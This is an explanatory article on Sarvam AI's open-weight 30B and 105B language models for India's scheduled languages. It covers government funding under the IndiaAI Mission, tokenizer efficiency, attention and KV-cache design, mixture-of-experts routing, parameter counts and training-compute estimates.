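# Sarvam's open-weight 30B and 105B models for Indian languages

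## Sarvam and Indian-language models before 2026

Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, announced two language models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It released them for anyone to download and run on 6 March, under a licence that permits commercial use and modification, according to Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B and 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026). Sarvam trained both models in India on computing from a government programme, the IndiaAI Mission, and designed them to handle the 22 scheduled languages, which are those listed in the Eighth Schedule of the Indian Constitution.

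### Basic concepts

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the program computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, chooses one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The calculation uses parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed when people use the model. The "30B" and "105B" in the names of Sarvam's models are their approximate parameter counts in billions. A larger model can usually retain more facts and languages, but it needs more memory to run.

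Developers train such a model in two stages. During pre-training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, now typically trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. An algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This stage usually takes most of the computing, and the model's grammar and general knowledge come mainly from it. The pre-trained model can continue a document but is poor at answering questions or following instructions, so developers train it further, in post-training, on example questions with good answers. They then typically have it attempt many tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed.

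An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code. Sarvam and the Indian government generally call such models "open source". With open weights, a company can make a new model more cheaply by further training one that somebody else has pre-trained. Sarvam did this in 2025, but it pre-trained its 2026 models itself.

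### Why Indian languages are hard for language models

The scheduled languages belong to four language families. They are written in 12 scripts, according to Sarvam AI's release post, *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. Hindi and Marathi both use Devanagari, while Tamil, Odia and others each have their own script, and a few languages, such as Sindhi, are written in more than one. A model therefore gets less help from related languages than it does with European languages, most of which share an alphabet.

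Many Indians do not type in these scripts. In messages and on social media, they often write romanized text, which is an Indian language in Latin letters. Spelling is not standardized, so the Hindi word for "not" may be written *nahi*, *nahin* or *nhi*. Writers also mix in English words, as in *kal meeting hai kya?* ("Is there a meeting tomorrow?"). A model that learned Hindi from newspapers in Devanagari has been trained on little text like this.

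The larger difficulty is the shortage of text. FineWeb, an open collection of web text for pre-training, contains over 14 trillion English words, while FineWeb2, its multilingual counterpart, contains 11.17 billion words of Hindi. These figures come from *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), a paper by researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia and at AI4Bharat, a group at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras that works on Indian languages. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, yet the English collection is more than 1,200 times larger. Most other Indian languages have less text online than Hindi. For Santali and Manipuri, the researchers had to set up specialised pipelines to produce training text.

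Developers can respond by gathering more human writing from books, scans and transcripts, or by generating text, mostly by machine translation from English. The open collections available before 2026 were small by English standards. IndicCorp v2, which consists of human writing, has 20.9 billion tokens, and Sangraha, which mixes human, translated and romanized text, has 251 billion across 22 languages. Translation adds text quickly, but the Nvidia and AI4Bharat researchers note that it can change the meaning, damage a document's structure or produce stilted and repetitive language, and that automatic romanization tends to spell words inconsistently, so even a passage that reads fluently can be poor training material. The researchers' own corpus, about 2.83 trillion tokens translated from English, appeared in October 2026, too late for the models that Sarvam released in March.

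Test material in Indian languages is also scarce. A developer who translates an English exam into Kannada may change the meaning of the questions, and even an accurate translation keeps assumptions from the place where the exam was written. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model knows much about Karnataka.

### Sarvam's first models

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar, who had both worked at AI4Bharat, founded Sarvam in August 2023. That December, the company raised about $41 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Lightspeed. Peak XV and Khosla Ventures also invested.

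Sarvam's first notable model, Sarvam-1, came out in October 2024 with 2 billion parameters, under the company's own research licence. The Nvidia and AI4Bharat researchers list its training corpus at 2 trillion tokens in ten Indian languages, with neither the data nor the code that produced it public. Token counts from different developers are only roughly comparable because each developer splits words differently. Even so, 2 trillion tokens is about eight times the size of Sangraha, and FineWeb2 has only 11 billion Hindi words, so ordinary web pages seem unlikely to have supplied most of the corpus. Machine-generated text very probably filled much of the gap.

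Sarvam also built on other companies' models, including Google's open-weight Gemma 3, which it used to make a translation system. Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* reports that the system translates single paragraphs in all 22 scheduled languages and long, structured documents in 15 of them. Sarvam used it inside Samvaad, its platform for conversational agents, which by then had handled more than 10 million conversation turns.

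Sarvam-M followed in May 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Sarvam adapted the 23.6-billion-parameter model from Mistral Small, a model by the French company Mistral AI, rather than pre-training it from scratch (Artificial Analysis, *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B*, 2026). It was a "hybrid" reasoning model that could either answer directly or first write out intermediate steps.

The timing was awkward because the government had chosen Sarvam a month earlier to build a national model from scratch, and the company's largest model now relied on French pre-training. That June, Das (2025) reported in *Sarvam AI Charts Full-Stack Future With Model, Apps*, an article for the newspaper Mint, that Sarvam had faced criticism over both its state support and its "innovation route". According to Das, its founder and investors responded that Sarvam would build applications along with its models, as the large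 technology companies do. This strategy did not fully answer doubts about whether Sarvam could pre-train a large model. Those doubts were reasonable at the time, since the model it had promised the government was to be sixty times the size of Sarvam-1, and they could be settled only by the 2026 models.

The definition of an Indian model is disputed. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) sorts models into three tiers, with Sarvam 30B and 105B in the first and foreign models that Indian firms have adapted in the last. Sarvam-M fits the description of the last tier.

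### The IndiaAI Mission and the selection of 2025

The Union Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, according to a minister's reply in the upper house of Parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025). Its budget is ₹10,371.92 crore over five years (Press Information Bureau), which is about ₹104 billion, or roughly $1.25 billion at the exchange rate of the time. *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute* (Agrawal, 2024) reports the breakdown a minister gave in a written answer to the lower house: 44 percent for computing capacity, 19 percent for an Innovation Centre to develop Indian foundation models (large general models that others can adapt to many tasks), 18.7 percent for financing startups, and the rest for smaller items.

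By February 2026, IndiaAI, the division of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) that runs the Mission, had received ₹400.94 crore, or 3.9 percent of the Mission's total budget, according to the blog veda.ng, which drew on a parliamentary answer from that month.

The Mission mostly subsidises the hire of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train models, rather than buying them. Private data-centre operators bid hourly prices, the ministry (MeitY) admits operators to a panel, and approved users hire the chips at the subsidised rate. MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) put the pool at 34,333 GPUs and listed the winning bids. The version of Nvidia's H100 used for large training runs cost ₹153 an hour on demand and ₹134.10 an hour when hired for a month. By March 2026 the pool had passed 38,000 GPUs from 14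 providers, according to a minister's statement in FinTech BizNews' *AI Capabilities Fit To Local Languages, Use-Cases* (2026).

The ministry opened its call for foundation models on 30 January 2025. Startups, researchers and companies could apply, alone or as a consortium that would later become a single legal entity. IndiaAI's *Information Webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models* describes a rolling process in which officials accepted proposals until the 15th of each month, evaluated them within a month, and invited shortlisted applicants to present in detail. Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission* reports the criteria that Abhishek Singh, the official in charge of IndiaAI, gave in a question session. Applicants needed a record in AI research and experience building models, and were to use diverse and representative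 Indian data. Singh said that a proposal could build on an existing open-source model if it convinced the experts, so the Mission's rules allowed the method behind Sarvam-M.

IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models* records 506 proposals by the close of the third round on 30 April 2025. Sarvam's was the first to be selected, and the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the choice on 26 April. Lokmat Times' *Sarvam AI selected to build India's 1st artificial intelligence foundational model* puts the number of proposals at 67, presumably those from the first round. Three more startups, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI, were selected in May, and the total had reached 12 by February 2026.

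MeitY described Sarvam's task as building an open-source model with 120 billion parameters for governance and public services. Sarvam AI's *The government of India selects Sarvam* (2025) committed the company to building the model from scratch and working with AI4Bharat. In it, Kumar named three planned versions: Sarvam-Large for advanced reasoning, Sarvam-Small for real-time use and Sarvam-Edge for small devices. The two March 2026 models match the first two in purpose, though the larger has 105 billion parameters rather than 120 billion.

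### What the state paid and what it received

The government's Press Information Bureau puts Sarvam's "financial and compute support" at ₹246.72 crore, a little under $30 million, in *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that Sarvam got 4,096 H100 chips from the data-centre company Yotta, and its *Sarvam AI to Open-Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs* adds that Sarvam had them for six months.

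Published accounts disagree on how much of the cost the state bore. At the launch of the call, MeitY offered to cover up to 40 percent of eligible users' computing costs (*Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives*, 2025). The Outlook Business report on Yotta's chips gives a matching figure, a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore on a bill of ₹246.71 crore. But it also quotes an unnamed person close to the matter as saying that foundation models receive a 100 percent subsidy and that the 40 percent rate is for other work. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026) gives a third figure of up to 25 percent, through grants and equity.

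Running 4,096 chips for six months makes about 18 million GPU-hours, so ₹246.7 crore works out to roughly ₹137 an hour. That is close to the lowest bidder's price of ₹134.10 an hour for an H100 on monthly hire, so ₹246.7 crore looks like the full price of the computing. The Press Information Bureau counts all of it as support. Either the state covered the entire bill in some form, or the bureau reported the value of the computing rather than the public share of it. The ministry has not published the contract, which would show which is true.

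Sarvam's subsidy of ₹98.68 crore was at first the Mission's largest, but in September 2025 BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay, won ₹989 crore (Agarwal, 2025, *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*). That award alone is more than twice all the money IndiaAI had received by February 2026, so these sums are best read as commitments, much of which the government had yet to pay.

In return, the state got the right to use the models, public access and possibly a small stake in the company. Singh had said at the outset that winners could sell their models but that the government would "retain full autonomy" to use them for the public good. Applicants keep the intellectual property, according to Sachdeva's *From Proposals to Products*, an overview for the Indian think tank IMPRI.

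In its April 2025 statement, Sarvam did not promise to publish the weights. Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, objected publicly that taxpayers were funding a model that would not be open. Kumar replied that the government was supplying computing in exchange for equity. Singh later confirmed that the models the Mission sponsored, including Sarvam's, would be publicly available, a decision Outlook Business attributes to pressure from Chopra and others. Sarvam released both models in March 2026, as promised, under the Apache 2.0 license. The license gives everyone much the same freedom as the government's reserved right of use, which makes that right nearly redundant for these two models.

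The equity is the least documented part. IndiaAI's terms for the call offered grants or computing credits first and equity-based funding later. The Free Press Journal, citing the Economic Times, reported that the state holds convertible debentures in Sarvam, which are loans that turn into shares, and that these would probably become a stake of 1 to 2 percent. The parliamentary answer of February 2026 does not give the terms. At investors' June 2026 valuation of $1.5 billion, such a stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. The upper figure is about what the computing cost.

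## How the two models are built

Both models are transformers, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number. A table turns each number into a vector, a list of 4,096 values. A stack of layers, 19 in the 30B and 32 in the 105B, updates these vectors one layer at a time. A final step turns the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

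In each layer, attention lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each vector on its own. Sarvam's main design choices concern the tokenizer, how attention stores earlier tokens, and the split of the feed-forward network into many small ones.

### The tokenizer

Developers usually build a tokenizer by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes or characters, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. A script that hardly occurs in the sample gets few or no merges. Each Odia or Devanagari character takes up three bytes, so in the worst case a single letter becomes three tokens.

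*BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) found that Sarvam-M's vocabulary of 131,000 tokens had none from the Odia script. Sarvam-M's tokenizer split a six-word Odia sentence meaning "Odia is the official language of Odisha state" into 99 tokens.

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, measures a tokenizer's efficiency, and lower values are better. Sarvam AI reports that its 2026 tokenizer encodes Indian languages more efficiently than other open tokenizers, with large gains in Odia, Santali and Manipuri. Shravan compared it with his own tokenizer by measuring fertility on FLORES-200, a collection of 2,009 sentences translated into many languages.

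| Language | Sarvam 30B | Gemma 3 | GPT-OSS-120B | Sarvam-M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.27 | 1.24 |
| Hindi | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.64 | 1.94 | 2.67 |
| Marathi | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| Bengali | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2.33 | 2.92 | 7.99 |
| Assamese | 2.82 | 2.82 | 2.76 | 4.72 | 8.59 |
| Tamil | 2.36 | 2.36 | 3.15 | 3.59 | 12.28 |
| Telugu | 2.32 | 2.83 | 3.05 | 3.70 | 13.23 |
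| Kannada | 2.56 | 3.26 | 3.30 | 3.83 | 14.90 |
| Malayalam | 2.94 | 3.33 | 3.50 | 4.74 | 16.16 |
| Gujarati | 1.93 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.62 | 9.91 |
| Punjabi | 1.63 | 2.82 | 2.72 | 3.20 | 8.19 |
| Odia | 1.97 | 4.83 | 6.79 | 18.18 | 16.78 |
| Mean of the 11 Indian languages | 2.14 | 2.70 | 3.10 | 4.87 | 10.43 |

The size of Sarvam's tokenizer advantage depends heavily on which model it is compared with. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, a survey of new model designs, says the tokenizer is four times as efficient as others on Indian languages. That is about right against Llama 3.1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, whose mean is 9.36. Compared with Gemma 3, Sarvam uses a fifth fewer tokens, and most of that reduction comes from Odia, Punjabi and Kannada.

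A second outside measurement, vivekvar's *indictok-256k*, covers all 22 scheduled languages and also comes from the developer of a rival tokenizer. It reports a mean of 2.45 tokens per word for Sarvam, against 3.38 for Gemma 3 and 4.40 for GPT-4o. The gap is widest between the tokenizers' worst languages, with Sarvam needing 3.93 tokens per word and Gemma 3 needing 12.13. This supports Sarvam's claim about the smaller languages. The 30B and the 105B score identically, which is consistent with a shared tokenizer. Neither measurement covers romanized text.

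In the table, Sarvam and Gemma 3 have the same values to two decimals for English and for every language written in the Devanagari, Bengali or Tamil script, but different values for all the others. Both vocabularies have about 262,000 entries. Two tokenizers trained separately are unlikely to match this closely, so Sarvam probably started from Gemma 3's vocabulary and replaced some entries with pieces of Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam, Gujarati, Punjabi and Odia text. Raschka writes that Sarvam trained the tokenizer from scratch, but he gives no source.

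Adapting a tokenizer in this way is common. Shravan made his from one of OpenAI's, and *Technical Research Gnani.ai SLM / Tokeniser* describes how Gnani AI, another startup in the government's programme, extended an NVIDIA tokenizer. Adapting a tokenizer would not conflict with Sarvam's statement that it trained the models from scratch, because a tokenizer is a list of text pieces and rules for combining them, with none of the model's parameters.

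A lower fertility saves time because a model generates one token per pass through all its layers. A reply of 100 Odia words takes about 197 tokens with Sarvam's tokenizer and about 483 with Gemma 3's. At 50 tokens a second, a model would finish the first reply in about 4 seconds and the second in almost 10. Halving the fertility halves the number of passes needed for the same reply, and also halves its price if the service charges by the token.

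In practice, speed can increase by less than the reduction in tokens would imply. Rana and colleagues (2026), in *MUTANT*, built a tokenizer for Indian languages with 39.5 percent better fertility than Meta's Llama 4 tokenizer, and measured 44 percent more throughput. The increase would have been about 65 percent if time depended only on the number of tokens.

Shravan counted 51,474 tokens that contain Indian scripts, which take up a fifth of the vocabulary. He found that Sarvam's tokenizer uses 13 to 21 percent more tokens than his own on two sets of Python problems and 17 percent more on school mathematics. Part of the difference in mathematics arises because his tokenizer groups digits in threes. The extra tokens are a modest disadvantage for a model that Sarvam also promotes for coding.

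Fertility is more closely linked to the amount of computation a text requires than to the quality of a model's output. Chiu (2026) compared 24 tokenizers across 15 languages and found that no such measure predicted English test scores once model size was taken into account, but that the measures did predict how well models scored in each language on a multilingual test. A model may well have more trouble learning Odia if its tokenizer splits the text into fragments of letters. But languages with poor tokenizers usually also have little training text, and a correlation cannot separate the two effects.

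### Attention and the KV cache

At the average above, the six-word Odia sentence becomes about 12 tokens, and each enters the first layer as a vector. The vector for the last word, "language", should come to reflect that the sentence is about Odia and about a state. To do this, attention computes three shorter vectors for each token, called the query, key and value. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of every earlier token, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and adds the earlier tokens' values in those proportions. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, which can each pick up different relations between words.

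The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so a model keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with every token, and each user has a separate one. On a busy server, the caches can take more memory than the model itself.

Sarvam 30B limits the size of the cache with grouped query attention (GQA). It has 64 heads with their own queries but only four sets of keys and values, so 16 heads share each set. Each key and each value has 64 numbers, so the model stores 2 × 4 × 64 = 512 numbers per token in each layer. Over 19 layers, at two bytes per number, one token takes 19 KiB. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the same value. A text of 131,072 tokens, the longest the model accepts, takes about 2.5 GB. With separate keys and values for all 64 heads, it would take 41 GB.

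The small number of layers also reduces memory use per token. Raschka lists 96 KiB per token for a model with the 48-layer backbone of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a popular Chinese model of the same size. That is five times as much as Sarvam's 30B model uses.

Sarvam 105B uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses keys and values instead of sharing them:

1. When a token arrives, the layer multiplies its 4,096-value vector by a matrix that reduces it to a short summary. It also computes a small key that records the token's position.
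2. The cache stores only these two pieces. Sarvam AI gives their combined length as 576 numbers, presumably 512 for the summary and 64 for the position, as in DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that made this form of attention widely known.
3. When a later token attends to this one, each head uses its own matrices to expand the shared summary into a key and a value. The key has 192 numbers, including the position part, and the value has 128.

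Software that runs the model can merge the expansion matrices with the neighbouring calculations, so it never has to write the full keys and values to memory. The position part stays separate because it changes from token to token, and including it would prevent this merging.

The saving follows from these sizes. Vultr's *How to Deploy Sarvam 105b on NVIDIA GPUs*, a cloud company's guide, gives the model 64 heads. For a text of 131,072 tokens, at two bytes per number:

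| | Numbers per token and layer | Cache per token (32 layers) | Cache for the full window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values | 64 × (192 + 128) = 20,480 | 1.31 MB | 172 GB |
| MLA | 576 | 0.037 MB | 4.8 GB |

A single user's uncompressed cache would fill more than two of the 80 GB H100 chips that Sarvam trained on. The compressed cache is about 36 times smaller, which is consistent with Raschka's figure of 36 KiB per token.

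The 105B stores 576 numbers per layer and the 30B stores 512, although Sarvam AI describes MLA as reducing memory further than the 30B's method. MLA gives the larger model richer attention for nearly the same memory, since each of its 64 heads works with its own, longer keys and values. The evidence that this improves a model comes from DeepSeek. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka describes the company's experiments with an earlier model, in which GQA did somewhat worse than ordinary attention and MLA slightly better. Raschka knew of no more recent like-for-like comparison in March 2026, and notes that MLA is harder to implement. The simpler method was a reasonable choice for the smaller model, which Sarvam meant for fast replies in phone calls.

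Neither cache is unusually small for 2026. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model released the same month, needs 8 KiB per token because it replaces most attention layers with a component whose memory use does not grow with the length of the text.

### Context length

The context window is the longest text a model can handle at once, counting both the input and the reply. Both models have a window of 131,072 tokens, usually written 128K. How much text fits depends on how many tokens the tokenizer uses per word. At the rates Shravan measured, the window holds about 94,000 words of Hindi or 67,000 of Odia. With Gemma 3's tokenizer, it would hold only 27,000 words of Odia.

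To use a long context window, a model needs a way to tell positions apart as well as enough memory. Both models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on how far apart the two tokens are. The pairs that rotate quickly distinguish neighbouring words, and the slower ones distinguish distant passages.

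A model has trouble with texts much longer than those it was trained on, because the slow pairs reach angles it has never processed. Sarvam addressed this differently in the two models.

In the 30B, the rotation is very slow from the start. A setting called the base controls the speeds. Sarvam AI set it to 8 million, while the usual value was long 10,000. With heads of 64 numbers and a base of 10,000, the slowest pair completes a full circle in about 47,000 tokens, well within the window. The slowest pair needs about 30 million tokens when the base is 8 million, so it turns by less than two degrees within the window.

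For the 105B, Sarvam used YaRN, a method for extending a model's context window after it has been trained on shorter texts. YaRN slows the slower rotations by a chosen factor, 40 in the 105B, so that distant positions produce angles within the range covered in training. It leaves the fast rotations unchanged, which preserves information about the order of nearby words. With training texts of 4,096 tokens, a common length for the first stage of training, this factor would extend the window to 163,840 tokens, somewhat more than Sarvam specifies.

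Sarvam ran all its published tests of the 30B with at most 65,536 tokens, half the window, so they don't measure how well the model uses the longer texts it can accept. Sarvam AI's documentation page *Sarvam-30B (Deprecated)* gives a similar limit of 64K for the company's online service, which is now retiring the model.

### Mixture of experts

After attention, each vector passes through the layer's feed-forward network. In the first layer of both models, this is a dense network, a single large network that every token uses. Each of the other layers (18 in the 30B and 31 in the 105B) has 128 small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to 6 of them in the 30B and 8 in the 105B. Each of these layers also has an additional shared expert that processes every token.

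When the vector *x* of the last word in the Odia sentence reaches one of these layers, the router processes it in four steps.

1. **Scoring.** The router holds a vector *w*ᵢ for each expert *i*. It multiplies this with *x* and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function: *s*ᵢ = σ(*w*ᵢ · *x*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).
2. **Selection.** It adds a bias *b*ᵢ to each score and picks the 6 or 8 experts with the highest *s*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ.
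3. **Weighting.** It divides the original score of each selected expert by the sum of the selected scores, which gives weights that add up to one: *g*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ / Σ*s*ⱼ. The bias plays no part in this step.
4. **Combination.** The selected experts process *x*, and the layer adds up their results and that of the shared expert: *y* = *E*_shared(*x*) + 2.5 × Σ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*). The factor 2.5 is a fixed setting that strengthens the selected experts relative to the shared one.

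The layer adds *y* to the token's vector and passes the sum to the next layer, where another router chooses among another 128 experts.

The bias exists because routing tends to become uneven. An expert that does well early in training receives more tokens, learns more from them and so scores higher still, until a few experts process most of the tokens and the rest are wasted. Uneven routing also slows computation, because experts often sit on different chips and the whole group has to wait for the busiest one. Developers used to penalize uneven routing during training, but the penalty competes with the goal of predicting the next token. Sarvam's models instead use a method that DeepSeek introduced, in which the training program counts how many tokens each expert receives, then slightly lowers the bias of the busy experts and raises that of the idle ones.

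Suppose the router picks two of four experts, whose scores are 0.80, 0.62, 0.60 and 0.30. Without a bias, it picks the first two. If the third has been idle and now has a bias of +0.05, its total of 0.65 exceeds the second expert's 0.62, so the router picks the first and third. Their weights still come from the original scores, 0.80 and 0.60, which gives 0.57 and 0.43, so the bias sends work to the idle expert without inflating its weight.

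The sigmoid serves a similar purpose. Many earlier models used softmax, which makes all the scores add up to one, so raising one expert's score lowers the other 127. A sigmoid scores each expert independently. Sarvam AI reports that the sigmoid balanced the load better and reduced the collapse onto a few experts, and that the bias made routing more stable. It gives no figures for either effect.

According to NVIDIA, whose engineers helped Sarvam build the models, the shared expert handles what most tokens need, which leaves the other experts free to specialise. Any specialisation, such as in Tamil or algebra, develops during training rather than being assigned in advance.

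### Total and active parameters

Because of routing, the 105B model uses only about 10 billion of its 105 billion parameters for any one token. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *Sarvam*, each expert consists of three matrices. Two convert the 4,096-value vector to the expert's inner width, and the third converts the result back. The inner width is 2,048 in the 105B, so one expert has 3 × 4,096 × 2,048 parameters, or about 25 million. With 128 experts in each of 31 layers, the experts have almost 100 billion parameters in total. The 30B's experts are half as wide and have about 12.6 million parameters each.

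The same arithmetic for the other components gives the following breakdown, in billions of parameters. The 105B's attention figure assumes that Sarvam split the 576 stored numbers as DeepSeek did.

| Component | 30B, stored | 30B, per token | 105B, stored | 105B, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selectable experts | 28.99 | 1.36 | 99.86 | 6.24 |
| Shared experts | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.68 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
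| Dense first layer and routers | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Total | 30.0 | 2.4 | 103.9 | 10.3 |

The parameter totals per token match the active parameter counts that Sarvam AI publishes, 2.4 billion for the 30B and 10.3 billion for the 105B. This is good evidence that the published dimensions are right. In the 105B, the nine experts that a token uses in each layer account for about 7 billion of the 10.3 billion, and attention accounts for most of the rest.

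The table and Sarvam's active parameter counts both leave out the vocabulary. With about 262,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 values, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors has 1.07 billion parameters, as does the matrix that turns the last vector into probabilities. The 30B has both, which brings it to about 32 billion parameters. Looking up a token in the first matrix takes almost no computation, but the model has to use the whole output matrix for every token it generates. This raises the 30B's active parameters from 2.4 to about 3.4 billion, and NVIDIA's documentation lists it with 3 billion. The large vocabulary lets Indian-language text fit in fewer tokens, but it noticeably increases the computation the 30B needs for each one. For the 105B, the output matrix adds only a tenth to the active count.

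The number of active parameters roughly determines how much computation each token takes. A dense model of 105 billion parameters would need about ten times as much per token as Sarvam's 105B. But all the experts have to be in memory, because the next token may use any of them. At two bytes per parameter, the 105B takes up about 210 GB and the 30B about 64 GB. Sarvam and NVIDIA put much work into serving the models quickly within these limits.

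### What comes from DeepSeek-V3

Much of this design follows DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in December 2024. NVIDIA describes the 105B's attention as similar to DeepSeek-V3's, and its keys, values and cache entries have the same sizes as DeepSeek-V3's. Both models also choose eight experts plus a shared one, and have the same inner width of 2,048 for each expert, factor of 2.5 and YaRN factor of 40. The 30B also uses the sigmoid scores, the bias and the shared expert, but keeps the older GQA.

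Sarvam built Sarvam-M from an already trained model, but for the 105B it followed the published design of DeepSeek-V3 and trained its own weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in 61 layers, most of which have 256 experts. Sarvam could not reuse its matrices because they are built for vectors of 7,168 values, while the 105B uses vectors of 4,096.

Such borrowing was also common by early 2026. In a survey, Raschka found MLA in several other new models, including Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, and concluded that many different architectures work well. Raschka thinks differences in quality between such models probably come less from the architecture than from the training data and how developers use it.

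## How the models were trained

The downloadable files contain every dimension and setting of the two models, so outsiders can check the design. The training, which Raschka thinks matters more, is much harder to check. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from a few paragraphs in Sarvam's release post.

### Pre-training

Sarvam AI reports pre-training the 30B model on 16 trillion tokens and the 105B model on 12 trillion. The data included code, general web pages, specialised reference material, mathematics and multilingual text. Sarvam set the proportions after comparing several ablations, which are trial runs that differ in one ingredient. The final mixture favours reasoning, factual knowledge and software. Both models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2025, so a user or a search tool must supply information about later events.

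Sarvam does not say why it trained the smaller model on more text, but the choice makes economic sense. The extra pre-training is a one-time expense, and a small model saves money on every reply. Training the 30B also costs less than a third as much per token as training the 105B.

Sarvam pre-trained the models in three phases. The first, "long-horizon" pre-training, presumably used most of the tokens. The second was mid-training, in which developers usually switch to a smaller selection of better text with more mathematics, code and worked solutions. In the third, Sarvam extended the context window, which normally means training on much longer documents.

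According to Sarvam AI, the 105B model overtook the 30B on benchmarks "remarkably early in training", and the company sees this as a sign of efficient scaling. But the 105B does more than three times as much computation per token, so one would expect it to lead after training on the same amount of text.

Sarvam generated synthetic data for every category in the mixture and gave "a substantial portion of the training budget" to the ten most-spoken Indian languages. Even a tenth of the 105B model's training tokens would be 1.2 trillion, nearly five times the size of Sangraha, the largest open Indian collection described earlier. Much of the Indian-language text was probably translated, machine-written or repeated, because human writing could hardly have supplied so many tokens.

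Some of the training text may have been repeated, because a training token count can include several passes over the same data. In the government's model repository, Sarvam lists 4 trillion pre-training tokens for Sarvam-1, its first notable model, while Nvidia and AI4Bharat list a corpus of 2 trillion tokens. Sarvam presumably went through that corpus twice.

The other 12 scheduled languages, including Santali, Manipuri and Kashmiri, are not in the group that received a large share of the training. The tokenizer encodes several of them efficiently, but a model still has to learn each language from text.

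### An estimate of the computing

Pre-training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations under a standard rule, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. For each token, the model uses every active parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six.

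| | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10²³ |
| Sarvam 105B | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10²³ |

The same rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 105B model used a little under a quarter of that compute.

These figures are low estimates because Sarvam's active parameter counts leave out the vocabulary parameters. Sarvam AI's *sarvam-30B* (2026), the model's page in the government repository, describes the 30B's count as "non-embedding" parameters. Including the output matrix raises the estimates to 3.3 × 10²³ and 8.2 × 10²³.

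The rule also leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with all the earlier ones. This is minor for short texts, but for a text that fills the 30B model's context window, it is about four times everything the rule counts. The long-context phase therefore took far more computation per token than the other phases.

The largest omission is everything outside the two final runs. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At a third of that speed, which is plausible in practice, the two runs together would take about 0.8 million GPU-hours, or just over eight days on the 4,096 chips the government provided. Six months' use of those chips comes to roughly 18 million GPU-hours, so the two runs would account for less than 5 percent of that time.

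Part of the difference must come from ablations, synthetic data, reinforcement learning, failed runs and a 3-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA lists alongside these two. The chips may also have run well below a third of their top speed, since mixture-of-experts models are hard to train efficiently across many machines. Sarvam has published no breakdown. Because of the gap, nobody can infer the cost of pre-training from the size of the government's award.

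### Supervised fine-tuning

After pre-training, Sarvam trained the models on prompts paired with good answers. This works much like pre-training, except that developers usually count only the errors in the answer, so the model learns to write answers rather than prompts.

Sarvam collected prompts from open datasets and labeled them by subject with its own classification models to find which subjects had too few. It found that most public datasets consist largely of easy, similar and low-quality prompts, from which a model soon stops learning. To fill the gaps, Sarvam generated new prompts, guided by the mix of subjects in the pre-training data. It produced all the answers internally and filtered them for quality.

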